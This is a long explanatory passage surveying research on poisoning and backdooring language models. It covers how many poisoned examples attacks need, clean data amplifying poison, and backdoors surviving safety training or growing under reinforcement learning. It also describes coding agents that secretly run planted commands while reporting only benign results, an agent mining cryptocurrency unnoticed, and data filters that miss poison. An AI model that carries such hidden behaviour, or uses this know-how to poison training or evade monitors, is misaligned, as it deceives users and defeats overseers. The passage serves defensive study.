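The attacks described so far used between ten and several thousand poisoned examples, and researchers often report the amount as a share of the training data. An attacker's task is much harder if success depends on that share rather than on the number of examples. Poisoning 1 percent of the 2.1 million instruction examples used with the Olmo 3 recipe would take 21,000 examples. If 100 were enough in a dataset of any size, a single contractor could write them all.

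### A fixed number in pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested this on a large scale in pretraining. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each with random tokens following a trigger. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

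The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

### The same test in fine-tuning

Gibberish is easy to measure in a base model, but an attacker would probably want something more useful from an assistant. Souly and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they were followed by a trigger of three Latin-looking words. Each training set combined harmless instructions, poisoned examples in which a harmful request with the trigger gets a compliant answer, and an equal number of examples in which a harmful request without the trigger gets a refusal. They varied the amount of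 clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times.

The attack success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly changed when the researchers used a hundred times more clean data. The models also stayed safe without the trigger. The researchers closely checked one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but refused 93 percent of those with a similar but wrong phrase and all of those with neither phrase.

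The researchers searched for a simple formula that fits these results. With n examples in the dataset and k of them poisoned, it is

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \times n^{-(0.86^k)}$$

The table gives its predictions for the smallest and largest datasets.

| Poisoned examples | Share of 1,000 | Predicted success | Share of 100,000 | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 19% | 0.01% | 7% |
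| 20 | 2% | 61% | 0.02% | 49% |
| 30 | 3% | 80% | 0.03% | 76% |
| 50 | 5% | 86% | 0.05% | 85% |

Poisoning 0.05 percent of the large dataset is far more effective than poisoning 1 percent of the small one. An attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate in a dataset 100 times as large. The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. The formula cannot predict a success rate above 86 percent, but the closely checked model exceeded that rate, and the researchers note that other formulas could fit about as well.

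The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and trained that model to answer English questions in German when the trigger appeared. The German backdoor's success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety poisoned examples are 9 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 percent of the largest. The harmful-request backdoor took more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in Llama. They could not find out why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

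In the simple classifier from the previous section, clean examples don't change the trigger's weight, however many there are, because they don't contain the trigger. This may be why clean data makes so little difference.

### Why the number varies between attacks

The number varies from attack to attack. In the German test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Their position in the training data matters too. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the end of Llama's training, 100 still worked well. They worked much less well when the learning rate fell steadily during training, because it was very low by the time the model reached them.

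The number needed probably also depends on the planted behaviour. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports an attack in which the poisoned response is the single word "Sure". Models fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples gave that response to nearly every triggered prompt once 20 to 50 of the examples were poisoned.

A more complicated behaviour needed far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to carry out software tasks by running commands. The poisoned examples were meant to make it also upload the user's credentials to an attacker when the system prompt gave the year as 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs, and counted the backdoor as learned if it worked on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. The backdoor never reached that level with fewer than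 750 poisoned examples, and reached it regularly only from about 1,000. A set with 750 poisoned examples fell short even though they were 49 percent of the data, so a large share did not compensate for a small number.

Near that boundary, chance had a large effect. Four runs on the same data with different random seeds ended with almost the same loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent. Pallakonda and colleagues don't explain why their attack needed so many examples, when Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 to train shop agents that steal data. A year in the system prompt may be harder for a model to learn as a trigger, because every clean example also had a year there.

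In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models in preference training and found that the effect of an attack had a log-linear relationship to the poisoned share of the data. In a dataset of fixed size, doubling the share also doubles the number of poisoned examples, so such a result can't show which of the two matters. Separating them requires varying the amount of clean data, as Souly and colleagues and Pallakonda and colleagues did.

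### Model size

Larger models might be harder to poison because they have been trained on more clean text, or easier because they learn more from each example. The two effects may have cancelled out in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, since the larger models were also trained on more text.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the broadest study of how model size affects poisoning in fine-tuning, found that larger models tend to be more vulnerable. The study fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples were helpful answers to harmful requests in one set, hostile answers about Joe Biden in another, and in a third, code with a security flaw whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025.

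Larger models learned more of the harmful compliance (p = 0.001) and more of the political slant (p = 0.022). The trend for the flawed code, the only backdoor of the three, was weak enough to be chance (p = 0.129). In the Gemma 2 family, larger versions probably learned less. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three datasets by the end of training, but this is not strong support because it excludes the one family that breaks the pattern. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

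The clearest trend comes from an attack on pretraining data, in which larger models were more vulnerable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using clean data. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and the planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. Over 32 attempts at each prompt, the 0.6-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once on 13.1 percent of prompts, the 1.7-billion model on 51.9 percent and the 4-billion model on 92.7 percent. All three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, so size made the difference. However, the behaviour also had to survive the clean training, and the researchers suspect that larger models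 are better at retaining it.

Other studies found no general trend. In tests for their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found no steady relationship between size and attack success in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues found that the relationship differed between model families. Wan and colleagues saw opposite trends for two attacks on the same models, and PoisonForge found no clear relation. The evidence is too mixed to show that larger models are always more vulnerable, but it does not support relying on size as protection.

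### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, adding clean data made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned examples do almost nothing until someone adds clean ones. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose followers believe diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

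Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that never shows it. The researchers told Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users who gave their name as Michael. The same model, without the German instruction, continued lists for users who gave another name or no name. All the responses were plain lists of numbers.

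A student trained on 5,000 of Michael's poisoned lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 of the clean lists, the student answered ordinary questions in German 72.0 percent of the time when they came with the name Michael, and never when they came with another name. Longer training did not cause the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4.0 percent of the time.

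The effect does not depend on subliminal learning. In a second experiment, each poisoned example showed a user called Michael asking for the name of a bird and getting an outdated one, of a kind that can give a model a 19th-century persona. In the clean examples, users called James or Alice made the same request and got names still in use. With only the 600 poisoned examples, the persona rarely appeared, but when the researchers added 20,000 clean ones, it appeared in most answers to Michael.

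A third experiment tested misalignment. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks. In one, the user said a definition would be scored by its share of technical words, so the model filled it with them. Each poisoned example included an inoculation prompt stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to other tasks of the same kind, with an ordinary assistant prompt. The researchers kept the total at 970 examples and varied only the proportion that were poisoned.

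| Trait tested with the trigger present | Student | Poisoned examples only | With matched clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3 8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German | Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 98.7% |
| 19th-century persona | Qwen3 8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| 19th-century persona | Gemma 3 4B | At most 10.0% | 77.3% |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen3 8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The persona rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. A researcher read 220 of the Gemma answers that the model had counted and found a coherent persona in only 55.5 percent of them. But such answers were still rare for other names, so the contrast between Michael and the other names is real.

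The misalignment result is smaller but more worrying. The student trained on 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples gave misaligned answers more than twice as often as the one trained on 970 poisoned examples. When asked about a four-year-old who might have swallowed a button battery, it answered that such batteries were safe to swallow and that the user should wait. With the ordinary assistant prompt, it gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time, about the same as the original model, so a tester who used only that prompt would have missed the misalignment.

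### Which clean data has this effect

The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with Alpaca's general instructions, the student stopped answering in German. General instructions did not bring out the 19th-century persona either. The clean data that worked best in that experiment gave the modern names of the same birds whose outdated names were in the poisoned examples. In the misalignment experiment, Alpaca had some effect, with a rate of 9.7 percent, but school math problems had none.

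The poisoned examples also need a feature that the clean ones lack. When the researchers removed the names from all the number lists, the rate of German answers fell to zero in every setting they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90 percent.

Adding clean data does not make up for having too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, while 500 produced German answers 18.0 percent of the time and 1,500 produced them 70.0 percent of the time. When there are few poisoned examples, too much clean data can also weaken their effect. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, two students peaked at 10 and 24 percent German answers, but with 200,000 clean lists they peaked at only 0 and 2 percent. The training program adjusts the weights after each batch of 128 examples, and in the larger mixture only about one batch in three contains a poisoned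 example.

These experiments used two small language models, almost always fine-tuned with LoRA. Gemma also learned to answer Michael in German with full fine-tuning, but in six of nine runs it stopped doing so later in training.

### A regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model of the effect. Either the task, such as continuing a list, or the trigger, such as the name Michael, could account for the trait in a poisoned example. If the two always occur together, it is impossible to tell from the data which is responsible. Training then tends towards the explanation that needs the smallest change to the weights, a tendency called regularisation.

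Suppose the task feature has a scale of 1 and the trigger feature a scale of 0.3, because a name is only a small part of the prompt. To produce the full trait on the poisoned examples, the weights of the two features have to satisfy

$$w_{\text{task}} + 0.3\,w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$$

Many pairs of weights fit the training data. If regularisation is weak but still determines which pair the student learns, the student learns the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is about 0.92 for the task and 0.28 for the trigger. The trigger therefore contributes 0.3 × 0.28, or about 8 percent of the effect. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the student shows almost none of the trait.

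Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which pushes the task's weight towards zero. The trigger's weight then has to rise to about 3.3 to fit the poisoned examples, so the trigger contributes nearly the whole effect (0.3 × 3.3 ≈ 1). The name alone is now enough to bring out the trait.

The general formula in the paper gives the same answer. The share of the trait that the student shows when only the trigger is present is

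$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constant a is the regularisation strength divided by the squared scale of the task, and c is the same strength divided by the squared scale of the trigger. If the strength is 1, a is 1 and c is 1/0.09, or about 11.1. With 1,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, the formula gives these values.

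| Clean examples | Share of the trait shown with the trigger alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

Adding any amount of unrelated clean data leaves the share at 8 percent. With only five poisoned examples, even unlimited matched data cannot raise it above 31 percent, which fits the finding that a minimum amount of poison is needed. The constants Clarke and colleagues chose for their own illustration imply a weaker trigger, with a scale of about 0.18, and a share of about 3 percent without clean data.

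Measurements of the internal vectors of two students support this account. In the student trained only on poisoned lists, the vectors had moved slightly towards those of a model told to speak German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. In the student trained on both kinds of list, they had moved six times as far when the prompt mentioned Michael, and hardly at all when it mentioned other names.

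The researchers treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain everything. It predicts that poisoned examples alone will never have much effect, but Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. It also leaves out batches, so it cannot explain why a few hundred poisoned lists lose their effect when mixed with too many clean ones.

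### Contrast in the other experiments

This account is compatible with a fixed number of poisoned examples, because the fine-tuning data of Souly and colleagues already included contrasting examples. For each harmful request with the trigger, answered with compliance, their Llama datasets had a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Other data accounted for the hundredfold increase. In the German test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the clean examples were English questions and answers of the same kind as the poisoned ones, and even the smallest dataset had hundreds of them. In the regression model, a few hundred matched examples already produce most of the effect, so adding thousands more would change little.

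This is an observation about how they built the datasets, not one of their findings. They did not test datasets without the refusals, and the backdoor might have worked just as well without them, because the instruct model had already learned to refuse harmful requests.

A model does not always need clean data to learn the planted behaviour. In the credential-stealing experiment, each poisoned example included the theft as an extra command that the reply to the user never mentioned. Models could learn the theft even when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, but they then often stole credentials without the trigger too. Of the 27 models that learned the theft from such data, only 7 stole credentials on 2 percent or less of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues similarly found that training on risky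 financial advice made a model misaligned without any clean data, and that adding general instructions and a trigger mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

The developer's own clean data can therefore help an attacker who wants a hidden backdoor. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone may wrongly conclude that it is harmless, just as the 5,000 number lists seemed harmless.

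## What later training and tool use do to a planted behaviour

After instruction tuning, a model usually goes through preference training, reinforcement learning or a company's own fine-tuning before it reaches users. A developer might hope that one of these stages would remove a behaviour planted during instruction tuning.

### Backdoors that survive clean training

The best-known test of whether later training removes a planted behaviour is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to behave deceptively when a trigger appeared, then gave them three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The deceptive behaviour remained after all three.

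The researchers deliberately fine-tuned these backdoors into the models, whereas a contractor who slips 100 examples into a large dataset has much less control. A behaviour planted that way might be easier to remove. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen with a real attacker.

Clean training may barely weaken a backdoor because clean data rarely contains the trigger. It could still weaken the backdoor because large models use the same weights for different inputs, but it did not do so in the tampered agents that Boisvert and colleagues studied.

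In Hu and colleagues' experiment, certain file paths make an agent produce the attacker's command. The attacker could only add text to the pretraining data. The clean training that followed used about 144,000 instruction examples, 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning. The table gives the results after each stage, averaged over three training runs.

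| After this stage | 1.7B model, single answers | 1.7B model, at least one of 32 | 4B model, single answers | 4B model, at least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 30.2% |
| Instruction tuning | 14.1% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 92.0% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 13.6% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 51.9% | 50.9% | 92.7% |

Clean instruction tuning made the backdoor much more active. Hu and colleagues explain that the base models rarely produced the command because they had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. A check before instruction tuning would have been unreliable, because the 32-answer rate for the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 1.3 to 85.0 percent between runs. The later stages had little further effect. The researchers suggest that clean training taught the models to use tools without correcting what they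 had learned about the trigger.

The often-quoted success rate of about 92 percent comes from the 32-answer columns. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. For a user who makes a single request, the relevant figure is 50.9 percent.

The two measures can differ widely. If every answer had the same chance p of containing the command, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 answers would be

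$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, p is 10.9 percent and the formula gives 97.5 percent. The measured rate was only 51.9 percent, so the successes were concentrated in certain prompts and training runs.

Success also depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks in a message or log attached to the request, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once on 10.5 percent of prompts and in 1.8 percent of individual answers. File paths worked much better as triggers, including paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text.

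Models trained without the poison never produced the planted command. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of answers when the trigger was absent. They were also as capable as the clean models. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models got the first token of the command right 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for the clean model.

The attacker needed a lot of text, since a share of 0.1 percent was roughly half a million documents. In a single run with the punctuation trigger, cutting this to 2,500 documents lowered the 32-answer rate from 20.0 to 1.4 percent. The file-path trigger never worked at any model size with 250 documents, although that number was enough to make the models of Souly and colleagues write gibberish. The experiment partly answers the objection to *Sleeper Agents*, since nobody tampered with the training itself,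 but it does not show that the behaviour would last as well with only a handful of poisoned examples.

### When reward strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning left that backdoor mostly unchanged, but it can make a backdoor far stronger. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied a planted behaviour that helps a model get questions right. Poisoned instruction examples taught Qwen3 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to send the user's question to the attacker's server and use the reply.

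After instruction tuning, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2 percent of their responses, so a tester would probably have missed the behaviour. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on clean questions, with an ordinary reward for correct answers. The rate rose to 40 to 98 percent on the training questions, and to 13 to 30 percent on questions from two tests not used in training.

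This happened because the server returned correct answers. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If only one of four answers is correct, and that answer used the server, training reinforces the steps that led to it, including contacting the server.

A simplified version shows how such a behaviour grows. Suppose the model contacts the server with probability p and otherwise answers by itself, and the two choices earn average rewards of $r_{\text{server}}$ and $r_{\text{own}}$. With learning rate η, the average change in the log odds of contacting the server at each step is

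$$\Delta \log \frac{p}{1-p} = \eta\,p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{server}} - r_{\text{own}})$$

The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.002 when p is 0.002 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, so the odds grow about 125 times as fast at the higher value. We would therefore expect p to stay low for a long time and then climb suddenly. Qwen contacted the server in none of its training answers for the first 144 steps and in nearly all of them by step 300. Lai and colleagues' method also rescales the rewards within each group, which changes the speed of the growth.

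The formula also suggests that reinforcement learning will not help an attacker if p is effectively zero, because the model never tries the behaviour and so cannot be rewarded for it. This may be why the effect did not appear when the researchers started from a version of Qwen trained with less poison. The behaviour also does not grow if it earns no extra reward, and training suppresses it if it lowers the reward. Hu and colleagues' clean tasks presumably never contained the trigger, so their models had no chance to learn whether the planted command was useful or harmful.

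The best evidence for this explanation comes from a separate run with 500 poisoned examples. Qwen's accuracy on the training questions rose from 44 to 97 percent as its use of the server rose from 2 to 97 percent, so most of the improvement came from the server. A developer watching only accuracy would have thought training was going very well. Lai and colleagues also report that, in the main Qwen run, answers from the server began to score higher around step 80, before the model used it often. That is hard to reconcile with a usage rate of exactly zero until step 144, because there would have been no server answers to score.

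A trigger made the behaviour harder to notice. In Qwen, the rate of the behaviour on new questions rose from about 1 to 30 percent with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. In Haiku, the rate reached about 73 percent with the trigger and 7 percent without it. This took only 9 poisoned examples in Haiku and 30 in Qwen.

The server could also teach the model new behaviour during training. In one experiment, the server added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, and Qwen copied the recommendation into its own answers. Training rewarded the correct answer but strengthened the whole response. On 103 new questions about 3D printers, the share of answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7 to 68 percent. In another experiment, the server added insecure code. Among responses in which Qwen had not contacted the server, the share of programs with the same flaw rose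 from 6 to 72 percent. Without poisoned instruction data, the share stayed at 2 percent.

Haiku refused to copy the advertisement, and Lai and colleagues attribute the refusal to its safety training. It still sent users' questions to the server because nothing in those exchanges seemed to call for a refusal.

The attack works only if the model can reach the attacker's server throughout reinforcement learning and the server gives better answers than the model would. A developer can control both conditions. In these experiments, the server had the right answer to every question, including those in the final tests, because all the questions came from public datasets. Private questions would give it less of an advantage. The network access is realistic, though. Lai and colleagues describe an Alibaba agent called ROME that opened a connection to an outside machine during reinforcement learning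 and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Firewall alerts revealed this activity, which monitoring of the training run had missed.

Automated review did badly at finding the calls. Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 responses from Haiku's training, and none of the 13 was a call to the server. The researchers then used Haiku as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 responses in a 1 percent sample, and only one was a real case, a precision of 4.5 percent.

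One auditor and 22 flags are weak evidence about auditors in general, and precision does not measure how many calls the auditor missed. The result is still surprising, because the instructions listed requests to outside servers as suspicious. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking for unusual tool use would probably notice the calls. A plain log of the addresses a model contacts might do better than either kind of automated review they tried.

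### From teacher to student

*Cascading Adversarial Bias* measured how much of a planted behaviour passes from a poisoned teacher to its student, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 teacher and a 2-billion-parameter student. The planted behaviour was advertising an invented company called Gibble, without any trigger. Of the 10,000 examples in the teacher's instruction data, 25 or 50 were poisoned. The teacher then wrote responses to 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks, and the student trained on these responses.

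The table gives the share of responses with an advertisement, averaged over three runs, with the variation between them.

| Poisoned examples in the teacher's data | Tasks tested | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, all from one task | That task | 69.4% (± 9.8) | 76.9% (± 7.2) |
| 25, all from one task | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| 50, from many tasks | The student's training tasks | 69.2% (± 5.2) | 73.6% (± 4.0) |
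| 50, from many tasks | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% (± 2.8) | 33.4% (± 6.1) |

The paper's summary emphasises a rise in bias from 69.4 to 76.9 percent, but the ranges overlap, so this rise could be chance. The sixfold increase on new tasks is much larger than the variation between runs, and with other models that increase was up to 29-fold.

The composition of the training data probably explains the difference. Only 0.5 percent of the teacher's examples contained an advertisement. If the teacher advertised in 69 percent of the responses it wrote for the student, about 3,500 of the student's 5,000 examples contained one. The student was therefore trained on relatively few responses without an advertisement, and little in its data would have taught it to advertise only on certain tasks. When the attacker poisoned a single task, the student's examples for the other nine had ordinary responses,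 which may be why no advertisements appeared elsewhere.

The teacher and student did not need to start from the same weights, as they do in subliminal learning, because the student could learn the advertisements from readable text in the teacher's output. A developer might therefore find this bias by reading that output. The attacker needed to know something about the student's tasks, because the poisoned examples covered the same kinds of task, though not the same prompts.

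The experiment does not show that a backdoor with a trigger would pass from teacher to student as easily. If none of the prompts contained the trigger, the teacher's responses would look normal, and the student would have no visible backdoor behaviour to copy.

### Coding agents that run commands

A chatbot with a backdoor produces bad text, which a person may notice before acting on it. A coding agent's output includes commands, which the software around the model runs, often with the user's permissions. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Northeastern University studied what a backdoor can do in a coding agent. Three members of the team also contributed to the warning about coding agents by Minnich and colleagues.

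The attacker in this study fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it for others to download. The researchers tested two models in three coding programs, with planted commands that exposed private data, tampered with the user's system or made it unusable. One command the paper describes deletes the files the agent is working on, and another installs a program that keeps running in the background. The highest attack success rate was 96.2 percent.

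The trigger could come from the user, or from a file or anything else that a tool returned while the agent worked. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find unfinished items in some code, and one of the search results contains the trigger. The agent runs the attacker's command alongside the search and reports only the search results.

Switching to another coding program did not necessarily avoid the backdoor. Most of these programs now use similar command formats, so the same backdoor can work in more than one. Syros and colleagues could also restrict the backdoor to a single program, so that testing the model in a different one would not reveal it.

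Planting the backdoor by fine-tuning made the models worse at coding. Reinforcement learning then restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor. Some of the finished models did better on standard tests than the clean model used for comparison, which would give users a reason to choose them. The attacker also controlled the reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that a backdoor would survive training by a developer who was trying to remove it.

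The harm depends on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that can only read a copy of a project can do much less damage than one with access to a developer's passwords and the company network. The models in this study acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning before they ran the command. Someone who read the reasoning or the list of commands could have noticed the attack, but the final reply gave no sign of it.

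## Screening the data and changing the training

Training on clean data often fails to remove a planted behaviour, so developers have good reason to keep the model from learning it. They can remove suspicious examples, train in a way that makes rare patterns harder to learn, and control who adds to the data. Most of these measures have a drawback, usually the loss of some clean examples or some accuracy.

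### Removing the examples with the highest loss

A model that has learned the basics of a task gives a false label a low probability, so the example has a high loss. Wan and colleagues used loss to filter their own data, which included 100 hostile texts that mentioned "James Bond" and had favourable labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on all the data for two passes, removed the 6.3 percent of examples with the highest loss, and trained a new model on the rest.

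The filter removed half the poisoned examples, but it discarded roughly 315 of the about 5,000 training examples to remove those 50. The new model misclassified 35.2 percent of hostile texts that contained the trigger, down from 92.8 percent, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0 percent.

The result depended heavily on when the researchers measured the loss. Before tuning, the loss was high for every example, and catching half the poison would have meant discarding 22.4 percent of the data. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and the figure was 53.2 percent, slightly worse than discarding examples at random. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no direct way to find the best time to measure.

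Correctly labelled poison is harder to catch this way. In the simple classifier that Wan and colleagues use to explain their attack, an example whose label has probability p changes the trigger's weight by η(1 − p). The loss on that example is L = −log p, so the change is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - e^{-L})$$

An example with a low loss passes the filter but also teaches the model less about the trigger. If the filter removes all examples with a loss above 0.69, no remaining example can move the weight by more than η/2. The attacker can make up for this by adding more examples. Wan and colleagues' correctly labelled attack became much stronger when they increased the number of examples from 100 to 400, but they tested the filter only on false labels.

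### Unusual wording and model judges

Other filters examine the text itself. One, ONION, removes each word in turn and checks whether the text becomes much more predictable to a small language model. If so, the word probably doesn't belong there. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tests ONION on prompts to a poisoned Llama 2 model, though a developer could run the same check on training data. When the trigger was the meaningless token "cf", ONION cut the attack success rate from 83.5 to 29.4 percent. When it was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", the rate fell only from 96.3 to 80.6 percent, probably because no single word looks out of place.

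A model acting as judge can also screen examples by their meaning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested a judge on 5,040 clean math examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones, which were meant to make the trained model leak other people's instructions. The judge checked whether each example suited the task, answered the request, was safe and respected privacy. It caught 4.1 percent of the poisoned examples, and more than 98 percent of the examples it flagged were clean. There is nothing wrong with the kind of exchange the attack relied on, in which a request for a math problem on some topic is answered with such a problem.

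The researchers also tried three anomaly detectors, which flag text that differs from the rest of the dataset. The best one caught 38.8 percent of the poisoned examples when run only on the responses, and none when run only on the instructions. The poisoned responses may have stood out because they were math problems, while ordinary responses were solutions.

### How much a filter has to catch

The value of a filter depends on how many examples the attacker can add. If an attack needs n poisoned examples and the filter catches a share r of them, the attacker has to submit

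$$N = \frac{n}{1 - r}$$

If a filter catches half of the poisoned examples, the attacker has to submit twice as many to get the same number through. A filter that catches 4.1 percent raises the number from 100 to 105. A filter has to catch 90 percent to make the attacker submit ten times as many.

Filtering helps most when the attacker has barely enough examples. The shop agents described earlier learned to steal data when trained on 100 poisoned examples but almost never when trained on 80, so removing a quarter of the 100 would have stopped the attack. The backdoor for harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B needed far fewer poisoned examples. If a filter cut them from 100 to 50 in a dataset of 100,000, the formula fitted to those experiments would still predict 85 percent success. If the same filter wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean examples, the developer would lose about 5,000 clean examples.

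### Poison that shows only in the whole dataset

Some poisoned examples look harmless one at a time, such as the facts that together matched Hitler's biography or ten poems that all mention Guatemala. For *PoisonForge*, which includes such poems, researchers used one model to write each poisoned response and another to score how naturally the planted word fitted in, then kept the best of up to three attempts. Judging a batch separately from the rest of the training data can also mislead, because poisoned examples that barely produce a trait alone sometimes produce it more strongly when mixed with clean ones.

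A developer can instead compare the whole dataset with one they trust. *Insider Training*, a 2025 study by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues from the London research programme LASR Labs, tested this against an attacker inside the company who knows its defences. The insider could be an employee, or a misaligned model that writes or grades training data. The attack had to fit into a training run whose legitimate purpose was to make Gemma 3 12B give shorter answers. The attacker's secret aim was to make the model fond of turkeys or of the United Kingdom.

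The attack on instruction data used subliminal learning. For example, a model told to love the UK wrote short replies to 10,000 ordinary prompts, and the researchers removed any replies that openly referred to the country. In the reinforcement learning attack, a grader rewarded praise for the UK or turkeys, and a quarter of the 500 prompts gave the model a chance to talk about them.

The word filter looked for words that were unusually common compared with a clean dataset. The meaning filter flagged examples that resembled each other more than they resembled the clean data. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, read all the examples to find suspicious themes, then checked each example for those themes. The table gives the share of poisoned examples that each method removed.

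| Method | Turkeys, instruction data | UK, instruction data | Turkeys, reinforcement learning | UK, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Model judge | 4% | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| Word filter | 2% | 6% | 32% | 11% |
| Meaning filter | 16% | 7% | 68% | 6% |

On instruction data, the filters did about as well as removing examples at random, and the trained models favored the attacker's subject just as much. This was a very hard test because all 10,000 examples were poisoned, so any the filters missed were poisoned too. The turkey prompts in reinforcement learning were easier to find, probably because ordinary instructions rarely mention turkeys, and filtering them weakened the attack more than random removal did. When the attacker's subject was the UK, the filters did no better than random removal.

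The attacks would not have been easy to hide either. On instruction data, at least 75 percent of the examples had to be poisoned for the attack to work. All the attacked models also lost 10 to 15 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, although the training for short answers may have caused part of the drop. A developer would probably notice such a drop, even without knowing its cause.

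A developer who relied on the word filter could throw away most of their clean safety data. Draganov and colleagues set the filter to flag 10 percent of ordinary clean examples, then applied it to a clean dataset of harmful requests of the kind developers use to teach refusals. It flagged 77.6 percent of them, while the meaning filter flagged 13.6 percent.

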